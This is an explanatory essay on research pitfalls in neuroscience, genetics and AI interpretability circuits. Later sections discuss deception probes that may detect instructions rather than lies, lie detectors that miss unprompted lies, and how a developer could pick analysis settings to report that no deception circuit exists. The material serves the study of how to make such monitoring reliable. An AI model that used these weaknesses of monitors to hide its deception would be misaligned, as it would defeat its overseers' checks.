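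They also reviewed 30 candidate-gene studies from leading neuroscience journals, mostly of healthy people. Their paper uses an invented example to show how analysis choices multiply the number of tests. A team studies three variants and the connections between four brain regions. Four regions form six pairs, so there are 18 tests. If the team also tries two genetic models and analyses men and women separately, there are 3 × 6 × 2 × 2 = 72 tests, and the Bonferroni threshold falls to 0.0007.

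In the real studies, the number of possible comparisons ranged from 1 to 368. Most papers mentioned the problem of multiple tests, but only eight of the 30 fully corrected for it. Some teams seem to have thought the standard correction for voxels was enough, even though they also tested several traits or brain regions. Two of the seven teams that analysed subgroups adjusted for doing so.

These counts cover only what the teams reported. Seventeen papers described a single variant, and Grabitz and colleagues could not tell whether those teams had tested others and dropped them. Nine papers reported only dominant or recessive models. Some cited earlier work as the reason, while others had merged two groups because one was too small to analyse alone. Merging groups for that reason is sensible, but it gives researchers another decision to make after they have seen the data.

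Studies of genes and environment also involve a choice of environmental measure. The 2019 study of depression genes covered eight measures of depression and three kinds of adversity. A researcher who could pick any pairing would have 24 interactions to test for each variant, before choosing a genetic model or a subgroup. This freedom may partly explain why so many small studies of genes and environment reported positive results.

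### One brain dataset, thousands of answers

Carp measured how much such choices can matter in brain imaging by reanalysing a published experiment. Thirteen people had to respond to a signal, but hold back if a second signal followed. Carp listed ten steps in the analysis, such as blurring the images and correcting for head movement, and picked two to four common options for each. The combinations made 6,912 pipelines. With five ways of correcting for multiple tests, these pipelines produced 34,560 maps of the brain areas involved in holding back.

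Of the brain's voxels, 90.3% were significant in at least one of these maps, but none was significant in all of them. A researcher could therefore almost always find activity in a particular region, or find none there, if they wanted to.

With 34,560 attempts, though, a single significant result means little, and the share of maps in which a voxel is significant is more informative. That share reached 93% in part of the right temporal lobe, and 77% in a region of the right frontal lobe that other researchers had already linked to stopping. Carp concluded that the original findings largely held up. But their precise location depended on the pipeline, with the peak in the right hemisphere falling on 534 different voxels.

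Carp had no evidence that fMRI researchers chose their pipelines to suit their hypotheses. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues studied what researchers do when they choose their own pipelines. They gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles, and asked them to analyse the data as they usually would. Each team had up to 100 days to give a yes-or-no answer on each of nine hypotheses, such as whether activity in a certain region increased with the size of a possible gain.

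No two teams used the same pipeline. The share of teams reporting a significant result was 84% for one hypothesis, 6% for three others, and between 21% and 37% for the remaining five. On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority, where an even split would be 50%. On the most divided hypothesis, two teams picked at random would have given opposite answers about 47% of the time.

The maps behind these answers agreed more than the answers did. Most teams' unthresholded maps fell into one large group, within which the average correlation ranged from 0.44 to 0.85, depending on the hypothesis. Yet teams in this group gave opposite answers. A yes-or-no answer requires a cut-off, and two similar maps can fall on opposite sides of it.

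The teams' different cut-offs did not fully explain why their answers varied. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied the same threshold and the same definition of each region to every map, the answers varied about as much as before. The earlier steps had made the maps just different enough to change the answers. Researchers are still working out which steps matter most. Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025), in *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, call the root causes an open question and have published the results of 24 pipelines on 1,080 people so that others can investigate.

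A combined analysis of all the maps supported four hypotheses, including three that most teams had rejected. Many teams had probably missed real but modest effects, so relying on the majority result across pipelines can be a poor way to settle a question.

### How circuits depend on the settings

Circuit researchers also have many settings to choose. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) identifies six choices in how to ablate a network, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections and what to replace the original activation with. Seven earlier studies each used a different combination.

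They then retested the IOI circuit. Its original faithfulness score of 87% came from replacing the output of whole heads with averages at chosen positions in the text. Other choices gave scores above 100%, where the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does, or below 0%, where it favoured the wrong name. One of the settings with a typical score well over 100% ablated connections instead of whole heads. This is arguably the better test of the original claim, because Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections.

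Some of this disagreement arises because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues give the example of a tiny network, compiled with Tracr, that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each character. Replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, since the third character is third in any input, but setting it to zero destroys the information. The connection therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under replacement, and both results are correct. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the right circuit and to search for it, all three search methods they tried found it perfectly.

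Different questions cannot account for all the disagreement, as Méloux and colleagues show in their comparison of seven combinations of settings. On the Greater-Than task, the instruction-tuned Llama model gave these results:

| Scoring method | How it combines prompts | What replaces the activation | Edges in circuit | Answers that differ from the full model | Jaccard overlap with the median circuit |
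|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Sum | Value from another prompt | 23 | 20% | 0.417 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | Sum | Value from another prompt | 17 | 20% | 0.098 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | Median | Value from another prompt | 10 | 20% | 0.086 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | Sum | Average | 28 | 19% | 1.000 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | Sum | Average at each position | 33 | 41% | 0.298 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | Sum | Value from another prompt | 16 | 20% | 0.571 |
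| Clean and corrupted only | Sum | Value from another prompt | 16 | 20% | 0.419 |

The four scoring methods are fast approximations to patching every edge. The median circuit, in the fourth row, has 28 edges.

The lowest overlap, 0.086, is for the 10-edge circuit, which shares only three of its edges with the 28-edge median circuit. The difference in size explains part of this, since the overlap could not exceed 10/28, or 0.36, even if the median circuit contained all 10 edges. The overlap of 0.571 is what a 16-edge circuit would have if all its edges were among the 28, so that setting produced a smaller version of the same circuit. Yet six of the seven circuits match the full model's answers about equally well, so a researcher could not choose among those six by error rate.

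On IOI, two of the settings produced the same six-edge circuit. It disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts under one setting and 82% under the other, presumably because the settings also determined how Méloux and colleagues ablated the rest of the network. A faithfulness score therefore depends on how the circuit is tested as well as on the circuit itself.

### One task under 15,840 settings

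In August 2026 a researcher published a much larger test, motivated by the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems reach their decisions. Circuits are an obvious source of evidence for this documentation. The researcher asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file the same description.

The test used GPT-2 small and the IOI task. The researcher preregistered seven kinds of choice, including the evaluation metric, the type of ablation and the random seed, and took every option from published software. Combining the options gave 15,840 specifications, of which 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit, without human judgement, into a formal statement of properties such as its size and the layers it occupied.

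Two specifications picked at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement came from only 41.1% of the specifications and contradicted the second most common. The circuits had a median overlap of 4%.

No single choice was responsible for the disagreement. Fixing the evaluation metric, the most influential of the seven choices, reduced it only to 59.4%. Circuit size mattered more, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges and analysts who describe circuits of such different sizes will naturally disagree. When the researcher compared only circuits of the same size and removed size from the statement, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed.

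That 27.1% is an average over very different cases, as a comparison with random circuits shows:

| Edges in circuit | Pairs of discovered circuits with different statements | Pairs of random circuits with different statements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 0% | 0% |

Among small circuits, the discovered ones disagree less than the random ones, so the different settings do find something in common. Discovered circuits with 5,000 or more edges all lead to the same statement, but so do random circuits of that size, probably because so many random edges are spread over the whole network. The agreement between large discovered circuits is therefore not evidence that the settings find something in common. These circuits make up more than a third of the usable specifications. Excluding them would raise the rate of disagreement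 between circuits of the same size to about 45%, which is the relevant figure for most published circuits because they are small.

The exact percentages warrant caution. The researcher had to discard 52.3% of the specifications, one of the seven search objectives did not run, and specifications using some evaluation metrics were kept much more often than those using others. A different mix of remaining specifications could have given a different rate. The 73.2% is also not necessarily a lower bound. The researcher calls it one because the software lacked some defensible settings, but adding settings that supported the most common statement would lower the rate.

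The study also covers only one model and one task. The researcher preregistered a repeat on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, with a smaller grid and criteria for a successful replication. The repeat had not begun when the paper came out.

### When a claim is stable enough to file

The same researcher proposed a rule, called filability, for deciding whether a claim about a circuit is consistent enough to submit to a regulator. The developer first lists every setting that a competent analyst could defend, citing a source for each, and publishes the program that turns circuits into claims. The developer then runs all the combinations and calculates the share that support the commonest claim, written π\*. The claim is filable at a tolerance of α if

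π\* ≥ 1 − α

Suppose a developer runs 200 specifications, and 170 of them place a refusal circuit mainly in the last third of the layers. Then π\* is 170/200, or 85%. The developer can file the claim if the regulator tolerates 20% disagreement, since 85% is more than 80%, but not if the regulator tolerates only 10%. The IOI claim, with a π\* of 41.1%, would need a tolerance of almost 59%.

A practical advantage of the rule is that the regulator does not have to decide which setting is correct. But a developer could satisfy it by making the claim vaguer. For example, "the circuit includes some attention heads" would be true under nearly every setting. The developer could also fill the list with settings that hardly differ.

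A high π\* can be misleading even when the list is honest and the claim sounds precise. In the August 2026 study, circuits with 5,000 or more edges would score a π\* of 100%, even though random circuits lead to the same statement. A regulator who used this rule should therefore also ask for the π\* of random circuits of the same size, and reject the claim if that score is about as high.

### How preregistration works

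Preregistration removes the freedom to choose an analysis after seeing the results. Before looking at the data, researchers write down their hypothesis, the data they will use, their exclusion rules, each step of the analysis and the result that would count against the hypothesis. They deposit this plan in a public registry that records the date, then run the analysis and report the outcome, whatever it is. In the example of the frightening pictures, the researcher would have had to choose in advance whether to test the men, the women or the whole sample, and her false positive rate would have stayed at 5%.

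Researchers may still depart from the plan, as long as they disclose the changes. Grabitz and colleagues registered a plan to review 50 papers but stopped at 30 because the papers were so complicated. They also added unplanned simulations. Because they listed these changes, readers can judge whether any could have favoured a particular conclusion.

A harder case arose in the August 2026 study, where the planned method for calculating confidence intervals turned out to be invalid for one group of results. Devising a better method then would have meant choosing an analysis in response to a result, so the researcher reported those figures without usable intervals and explained why.

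Preregistration is easier to get around in circuit research than in brain imaging. A team that has not yet scanned its volunteers cannot know what the scans will show, but a researcher can privately analyse a public model such as GPT-2 small, find settings that work, and then "preregister" them. A plan is more convincing if it covers something the researcher could not have examined, such as an unreleased model or prompts that another team is keeping secret.

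A preregistered plan also specifies only one of the many possible analyses. If all 70 fMRI teams had preregistered their pipelines, each would have avoided selective reporting, but they could still have reached the same conflicting answers. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues make this point and recommend that researchers analyse complex data in several ways.

### Should every setting count?

In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every defensible combination of choices and report the spread of results. Carp's maps and the August 2026 study are examples. The work used to be laborious, but AI agents can now do much of it. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) describes agents that reproduced the main estimates of 324 finance papers and tested alternatives to each. One agent fixed the list of alternatives before any agent estimated them, so the results could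 not influence the list.

A multiverse analysis usually treats all settings as equally good. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* states explicitly that "all pipelines are assumed to be correct". The obvious objection is that some settings are worse than others and should not count.

That assumption is sometimes false. For two of the nine hypotheses in the study of 70 teams, seven teams produced maps that were close to the reverse of everyone else's. Four of the seven had used models that did not separate the effect of a larger gain from the effect of doing the task at all. Counting that error as a legitimate alternative exaggerates how uncertain the answer is. Circuit research has similar cases. Wu and colleagues showed that the standard fast scoring method can give a badly wrong score to a connection whose activation changes unevenly, so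 a conflicting result from that method is not a reason to doubt a more accurate one.

The objection justifies leaving out bad settings, but a researcher who decides which settings are bad after seeing the results regains all the freedom that the multiverse was supposed to remove. The reasons for excluding a setting have to be independent of its result. One good reason is that the setting does not fit the claim, for example when the claim is about connections but the setting ablates something else. Another is that the method fails on a network whose circuit is already known, such as the compiled networks that Miller and colleagues used. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes more gradual approaches that statisticians have developed, including giving some specifications more weight and dropping models that predict the data poorly.

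Such rules would probably reduce the August 2026 study's 73.2%, because its grid mixes settings suited to different questions, but they might not reduce it to an acceptable level. Nobody has yet shown which of those settings are wrong, so an analyst could still defend any of them.

The choice of settings is especially important when a developer hopes to find nothing. Suppose a model contains a circuit for deception, and each of ten defensible settings has an 80% chance of detecting it. If the settings were independent, the chance that at least one would miss it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Real settings are not fully independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a developer who could choose which result to report would still have a good chance of being able to say that a defensible analysis found no circuit. Reporting all ten results would prevent this. A single detection among the ten would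 be a reason to repeat that test with the same settings on new prompts, but it would not prove that the circuit exists, since one false positive in ten tests is not unusual.

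## Circular analysis

Reporting every setting does not help if all the settings share the same bias. In a circular analysis, researchers use the same data or the same score both to select what to measure and to measure it. A teacher would make this mistake if they picked the ten pupils with the highest marks on a test and then used those marks to judge how good the pupils are. Most of the ten probably are good, but some were also lucky that day, so the group's average on the next test will be lower.

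Corrections for multiple comparisons help to establish whether the selected pupils, voxels or heads differ from the rest, but circular analysis distorts the estimate of how much they differ. This can happen even when all of them are true positives.

### The best of 10,000 voxels

Suppose researchers scan 20 people, measure how anxious each one is, and correlate anxiety with the signal in 10,000 independent voxels. The signals are pure noise. The chance that any one voxel reaches a correlation of 0.75 is about 0.00007, so the chance that at least one of them does is

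1 − (1 − 0.00007)^10,000 ≈ 0.50

The best voxel will therefore typically have a correlation of about 0.75, but in 20 new people the same voxel's correlation would be zero on average.

A Bonferroni correction would usually prevent this false positive, because with 20 people and 10,000 voxels a correlation has to reach about 0.83 to pass. But suppose 1,000 of the voxels have a true correlation of 0.5 with anxiety. About four of them would reach 0.83 by luck. All four really are correlated with anxiety, but the researchers would report correlations of at least 0.83 for them. Anxiety would seem to account for at least 69% of the variation in the signal (0.83²), when the real figure is 25%. The stricter threshold makes this exaggeration worse, as it does in studies with low power.

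### Correlations above the ceiling

In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) investigated correlations that looked too high. In one study, 13 people were rejected in a game, and their distress correlated at 0.88 with activity in one brain region. Another study reported a correlation of 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and the brain's response to angry speech.

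Such values are suspicious because neither measure is precise. A measure's reliability is the correlation between its results on two occasions, and it limits the correlation that researchers can expect to observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Vul and colleagues estimated that personality scales rarely have a reliability above 0.8 and fMRI measures rarely have one above 0.7. At those reliabilities, even a perfect relationship between the two would give an expected correlation of √(0.8 × 0.7), or just under 0.75.

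They collected 55 papers with 274 significant correlations and asked the researchers behind each paper how they had calculated them. Researchers replied for 53 papers. In 28 of these (53%), they had selected voxels because they correlated with the trait, and then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. These circular analyses produced 66 of the 78 correlations above 0.74, the range considered implausible.

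Circular analysis can also make groups appear to differ. One of the papers reported that activity in the insula correlated with jealousy in men (0.88) but not in women (−0.03), while another region showed the reverse. The researchers had chosen the insula location because it had the highest correlation in men, and the other because it had the highest in women. Choosing locations this way could produce the same pattern from random data.

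The criticised researchers did not dispute that the correlations were inflated. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, argued that searching the whole brain is a valid one-step test of where a correlation exists, and that the published value only describes the data. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.*, also thought the criticism was overstated.

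The defence of the one-step test is sound if researchers correct properly for multiple comparisons, but the claim that nobody relied on the size of the correlations is wrong. In *Reply to comments*, Vul and colleagues (2009) pointed to a paper in which researchers said that brain activity accounted for 74% of the variation in a trait and a questionnaire for only 16%. The comparison was unfair because only the 74% figure came from a circular analysis.

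Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but blamed small samples and strict thresholds more than circularity. The explanations are compatible, because a small sample makes the noise larger and selection keeps the noise that favours the hypothesis. It is hard to know how much selection inflated a particular result without reanalysing the data. In the one such reanalysis that Vul and colleagues knew of, the correlation fell from about 0.81 to about 0.56, which cuts the share of variation explained from 66% to 31%.

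### Splitting the data too late

The problem extended well beyond studies of personality. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, checked all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 (42%) and could not tell whether another 20 contained one. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, because a claim may not depend on the circular analysis, or the distortion may be small.

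In one demonstration, they used scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was alive or whether it was pleasant. They first used all the data to select every voxel that responded differently between any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered scanning runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the type of object and the task with more than 90% accuracy, and it did about as well when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

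The split came too late, because the selected voxels were those that happened to behave consistently across all the runs, including the test runs. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the type of object remained at about 75%, even though the circular analysis had made both effects look equally convincing.

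In their other demonstration, they simulated a brain region that really was active, responding equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They located the region by comparing A with D, correctly adjusting for multiple tests, and then compared A with B inside it. The true difference between A and B was zero, but the test was significant at 0.05 in 20 of 100 simulations. Voxels at the edge of the region were more likely to pass the first comparison if noise had raised their response to A, and the same noise then made A look stronger than B.

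Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend avoiding selection where possible by mapping the whole brain and correcting for the number of tests. If researchers need to select a region, they can choose it by a criterion independent of the result, such as anatomy, or choose it with one part of the data and measure the effect with another. In cross-validation, they have to repeat the selection each time they set aside a different part of the data.

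Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and other researchers from both sides of the dispute later wrote *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* together. They concluded that slight distortions were common and severe errors less so. They also agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size, though some of them would still publish such estimates with a warning.

### Heads, layers and steering directions

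Circuit researchers make the same mistake if they rank heads, layers or features on a set of prompts and then report the effect of the top-ranked ones on the same prompts. The risk also arises in steering, where researchers add a fixed vector, called the steering direction, to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

Suppose a team has 32 steering directions, one for each layer of a model, meant to make the model refuse harmful requests. Each direction actually works on half of these requests. The team tests every direction on 50 requests, so each measured success rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If these errors are independent, the best of the 32 directions will appear to work on about 65% of requests, but it will still work on only 50% of new ones. In practice the overestimate would be smaller, because the team tests all the directions on the same requests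 and the errors are partly shared. With 5,000 requests, the overestimate would be at most about 1.5 points.

Researchers can also go wrong by selecting the prompts. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* gives a neuroscience example in which researchers find no overall effect of a treatment on a group of neurons, then divide the neurons by how active they were beforehand. The quiet neurons seem to become more active. But some neurons were in the quiet group only because their first reading was low by chance, and their readings would have risen without treatment.

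A similar problem can arise when a language model's answers vary from one run to the next. Suppose a team collects 100 prompts on which a model lied, and the model has a 50% chance of lying each time it answers one. On a second run, it will lie about 50 times even if the team changes nothing. If the team adds a steering direction before the second run, it could easily conclude that steering halved the number of lies. To avoid this mistake, the team needs to rerun the same prompts without steering for comparison.

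### Naming a feature from its strongest examples

In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that naming a neuron or a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly can be misleading. The texts that most strongly activated a single BERT neuron could suggest one clear concept in one collection and a different concept in another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* counts this among "interpretability illusions", explanations that look valid but do not reflect the network's computation.

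Checking a feature's name on more examples does not help if they also come from the texts that activate it most strongly. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 texts. The 40 strongest are all about lying, but only 96 of the other 960 are. A team that names the feature "lying" after reading 20 of the strongest texts and checks the name on the other 20 will find that it fits all of them. But the name fits only 136 of the 1,000 texts, so in a random sample of them it would fit about 14%.

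For a safety claim, the texts on which the feature is inactive matter at least as much as those on which it is active. If the collection contains 2,000 texts about lying, the feature misses 93% of them, because it is active on only 136. A developer who took inactivity as evidence of honesty would miss most of the model's lies.

Automated explanations like those Heap and colleagues scored can have the same weakness, because the score depends on which texts the language model has to judge. A fair test includes texts that activate the feature weakly and texts that match the explanation but do not activate the feature.

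### Judging a circuit by the score that found it

A less obvious form of circularity can remain when researchers test a circuit on new prompts. Many search programs look for the circuit with the highest faithfulness score, and researchers then cite high faithfulness as evidence that the circuit is right. If the score has a systematic flaw, the search will favour circuits whose scores are inflated by it, and the same flaw will affect their scores on the new prompts.

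Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often the worse of two circuits scores better on faithfulness. They used four tasks, including IOI and Greater-Than, for which researchers had already published circuits in ordinary trained models. They also used ten small semi-synthetic models, whose designers had specified the circuit in advance.

They compared circuits of equal size on faithfulness and behaviour. They measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts, and behaviour by how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model (or, on Greater-Than, a valid year) on 100 other prompts. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on behaviour.

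Faithfulness misranked circuits even without a search. Geng and colleagues randomly swapped some components of the known circuits for others. When they replaced the activations outside the circuit with values from another prompt, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on the four tasks in trained models, and 0.7% to 16.3% on the semi-synthetic ones.

They then ran four search methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits that each method found. In the trained models, faithfulness misranked 13.2% of pairs for the best method and 24.4% for the worst. The combined results for all four methods depended heavily on what replaced the activations outside the circuit:

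| Replacement in the faithfulness score | Misranked pairs, trained models | Misranked pairs, semi-synthetic models |
|---|---|---|
| Value from another prompt | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Average | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zero | 41.2% | 28.9% |

If faithfulness were useless, it would misrank about half of all pairs, so it is still a helpful guide in the first row. Its mistakes there were also small, because for the trained models the circuit ranked higher by faithfulness was worse by only one or two percentage points on average. Geng and colleagues tested each circuit three times on each of the 100 prompts, so one point is a difference of three answers in 300. Some of the circuits that did better in this test might not do better in a larger one, so the true rate of misranking may be lower than 18%.

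The other two rows need a different caution because Geng and colleagues always measured behaviour with values from another prompt. When a circuit scores well under zero ablation and badly on behaviour, the disagreement is partly due to the difference between the two tests. But some of the losses were too large to dismiss. Among the altered Greater-Than circuits, faithfulness under zero ablation misranked 53% of pairs, and the preferred circuit was worse by an average of 26 points.

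Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to the replacements. A circuit's components normally receive signals from the rest of the network. When those signals are replaced, a circuit can score well by tolerating the artificial ones rather than by doing what the full model does. The researchers tested this on 100 misranked pairs by restoring some of the original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, the better circuit then scored higher on faithfulness, including on new prompts. However, they had up to 50 attempts at each pair, and the restored signals may have given the circuits information they could not have computed themselves. The result makes the explanation plausible but does not provide a better way to score circuits.

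### What a random split leaves out

In the fMRI researchers' discussion, Nichols objected that budgets are too small to scan a second group of people just to get an unbiased estimate. Prompts cost little, so a circuit team can use one set to find candidate circuits, a second to choose among them, and a third, used only once, to measure the effect it reports.

Randomly splitting prompts from one template is not enough to support a claim about other templates. Suppose 20 heads all have the same average effect of 0.10 across IOI templates, but each head's effect varies from template to template with a standard deviation of 0.09. A team generates 1,000 prompts from one template, finds the strongest head on half of them and measures its effect on the other half. The selected head will typically have an effect of about 0.27 on the first half and almost exactly the same on the second, because both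 halves come from the template on which that head happens to be strong. Its expected effect on a new template is still 0.10.

If the team instead selects the head on 25 templates and measures it on 25 others, its effect will be about 0.13 on the first group and 0.10 on the second. The fMRI researchers similarly held that new scans of the same people are enough for a claim about those people, but a claim about people in general needs new people. Geng and colleagues' test is limited in this way on IOI because all the prompts, including the held-out ones, had the two names in the same order.

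A team also needs a second score that it did not use in the search, because new templates do not correct a flawed score. Geng and colleagues tried two alternatives to their main faithfulness score, both measuring how strongly the circuit favours right answers over wrong ones. On the circuits that the search methods found in trained models, the main score ranked the worse circuit higher in about 29% of comparisons across the three kinds of replacement, and all three scores made this mistake together in 8.5%. Requiring all three to agree would have caught about 70% of the main score's mistakes. It would have missed the rest, probably in part because all three scores come from the same run with the same artificial signals. A more independent check would be to predict from the circuit how the intact model will answer an unusual prompt, and then run the model on that prompt.

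## From a correlation to what a component does

A finding can hold up in new data, under a proper correction and a preregistered plan, and still not mean what the researchers think. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a general form of this error, in which researchers measure one quantity but make a claim about another. Repeating the study does not expose the error, because it gives the same result.

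### The chopsticks gene

Hamer and Sirota (2000), in *Beware the chopsticks gene*, describe an imaginary geneticist who wants to know why some people eat with chopsticks. He tests several hundred students and finds a genetic marker that accounts for nearly half of the variation in chopstick use. The result replicates in students at a second university. Two years later he learns that the marker belongs to an immune system gene whose alleles happen to differ in frequency between people of Asian and European descent. The two groups differ in chopstick use for cultural reasons.

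This is an example of confounding, in which a third factor makes two unrelated things go together. When the third factor is ancestry, geneticists call the problem population stratification. Imagine that half of the students come from a group in which 80% carry the allele and 90% use chopsticks, and half from a group in which 20% carry it and 10% use chopsticks. Within each group, the allele makes no difference. But 80% of all carriers come from the first group, so the share of carriers who use chopsticks is

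0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

Among non-carriers it is 26%, so the odds ratio is about 8. Recruiting more students from the same two groups would only make the geneticist more certain of the wrong conclusion.

A comparison within families would expose the mistake. A parent with two different alleles has a 50% chance of passing on each one, whatever the family's ancestry. If an allele contributes to a disorder, affected children will have inherited it from such parents more than half the time. Geneticists can also compare siblings who inherited different alleles. Both designs need more people than a study of unrelated people. For a variant that accounts for 5% of the variation in a trait, Hamer and Sirota calculate that 80% power requires 152 unrelated people, 432 people in sibling pairs or 651 in sets of two parents and a child. A simpler check is to test 15 to 20 random markers elsewhere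 in the genome. If the trait correlates with those too, ancestry is probably responsible.

Hamer and Sirota added that geneticists often blamed stratification when a finding failed to replicate, but few, if any, had proved a case. Low power and selective reporting can explain most of the failures in depression research without stratification. A well-documented case of stratification came later, from much larger studies. From 2012, several groups reported that alleles for tallness were more common in northern Europe than in the south, and concluded that natural selection had favoured height in the north. They relied mainly on GWAS data that eventually covered 253,288 people, and found the same pattern in siblings.

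Berg, Harpak and colleagues (2019), in *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank*, repeated the analyses on British data, and the pattern became much weaker or disappeared. The earlier GWAS had pooled people from many parts of Europe. Despite its correction for ancestry, a trace of the north-south difference remained in each variant's estimated effect and added up across hundreds of variants. The largest sibling study should have revealed the problem, but a software bug had left the same confounding in its results. Some selection for height may still have occurred. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* reports a correlation of 0.012 between an allele's recent rise in frequency and the evidence linking it to height, compared with 0.022 when the analysis did not control for family.

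Geneticists usually correct for ancestry with principal components, which summarise how each person's genome differs from everyone else's. This reduces confounding but often doesn't remove all of it, according to *Family-based genome-wide association study designs for increased power and robustness*. *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* (Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary GWAS estimates with estimates that controlled for the parents' genes. The two sets were imperfectly correlated for 27 of 30 traits, including educational attainment at 0.69, probably mainly because of stratification. Berg and colleagues expect the usual corrections to be good enough for finding strong associations, so the danger is greatest when researchers add up many weak ones.

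### Restless volunteers

Correcting for ancestry is standard in genetics but rare in neuroscience, as Bzdok, Wolf and Kopal (2024) point out in *Harnessing population diversity*. Head motion is the best-known confounder in brain imaging. It does most harm in studies of functional connectivity, the correlation between the signals of two brain regions over time, usually measured in people at rest. Movements of less than a millimetre weaken the measured connections between distant regions and strengthen those between neighbouring ones.

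Early studies reported that long-range connections grow stronger as children develop and are weaker in people with developmental disorders. *When remediating one artifact results in another* describes how the discovery of motion artefacts cast doubt on both findings. Young children and autistic people tend to move more in the scanner, and this movement would produce the same pattern. Van Dijk, Sabuncu and Buckner (2012) sorted volunteers into ten groups by how much they had moved. The groups had no other known major difference, but comparing them produced maps that researchers could have mistaken for evidence of differences in brain function.

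Modern software removes much, but not all, of the artefact. Kay, Montez and colleagues (2025), in *Motion impact score for detecting spurious brain-behavior associations*, studied 45 traits in 7,270 American children. They split each child's scan into moments with more movement and moments with less. A trait such as body weight does not change during a scan, so if its association with connectivity differs between the two halves, motion is distorting the result. After standard cleaning, motion significantly inflated associations for 19 of the 45 traits and masked associations for 17.

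When Kay and colleagues also discarded every image in which the head had moved more than 0.2 millimetres, only one trait still had significantly inflated associations, no more than chance would produce in 45 tests. The number of traits with masked associations did not fall. The stricter rule also left 384 children with too little data to include. Restless children may be of most interest in a study of attention, so excluding them to remove a confounder can bias the sample in another way.

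### What a deception probe may have learned

The confounders in studies of neural networks are in the prompts, because two sets of prompts that differ in the property of interest usually also differ in something else, such as length, wording or instructions. Head motion, a confounder in brain imaging, has no equivalent in a network because researchers can read activations without disturbing them.

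For example, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained deception probes on pairs of prompts that told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The model's answer, such as a statement about blue whales, was the same in both, so the probes couldn't rely on differences in the answer. But the instructions differed, so a probe that only detected the word "deceptive" would get every pair right. The researchers sensibly tested their probes on ten separate datasets of the model's own responses.

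Testing a probe only on new subject matter is not enough to show what it detects. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography worked perfectly on science and history, but according to the paper this "may reflect template rather than deception features". The replication at the second university in the chopsticks story had the same weakness. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a lie detector that was almost perfect on lies the model had been told to tell but close to chance on most unprompted ones. One would expect this if the detector mainly responded to the instruction, although unprompted lies may also differ from instructed ones in other ways.

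To find out, researchers need cases in which the instruction and the answer do not match. The percentages below are invented and give the share of responses that each kind of probe would flag:

| Instruction | Model's answer | Probe that detects lies | Probe that detects the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be honest | True | 5% | 5% |
| Be deceptive | False | 95% | 95% |
| Be deceptive | True | 5% | 95% |
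| Be honest | False | 95% | 5% |

A dataset with only the first two kinds of case cannot distinguish the probes, however large it is. A further check is to compare the probe with one trained on a randomised network.

### Reverse inference

Even without confounding, researchers can reason in the wrong direction. Brain imaging studies usually show that a mental process activates a region. In a reverse inference, researchers see activity in the region and conclude that the process must be taking place. For example, one team found that a brain area associated with reward was more active in rats suckling their pups than in rats given cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

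In 2006 Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, used Bayes' rule to work out how much such an inference is worth:

P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity)

Here P(activity) covers all the ways the region can become active:

P(activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) + P(activity | no process) × P(no process)

Activity in a brain region is strong evidence of a mental process only if the region is much more likely to be active when the process is taking place than when it isn't. The ratio of those two probabilities is the Bayes factor. Observing the activity multiplies the odds that the process is taking place by this factor.

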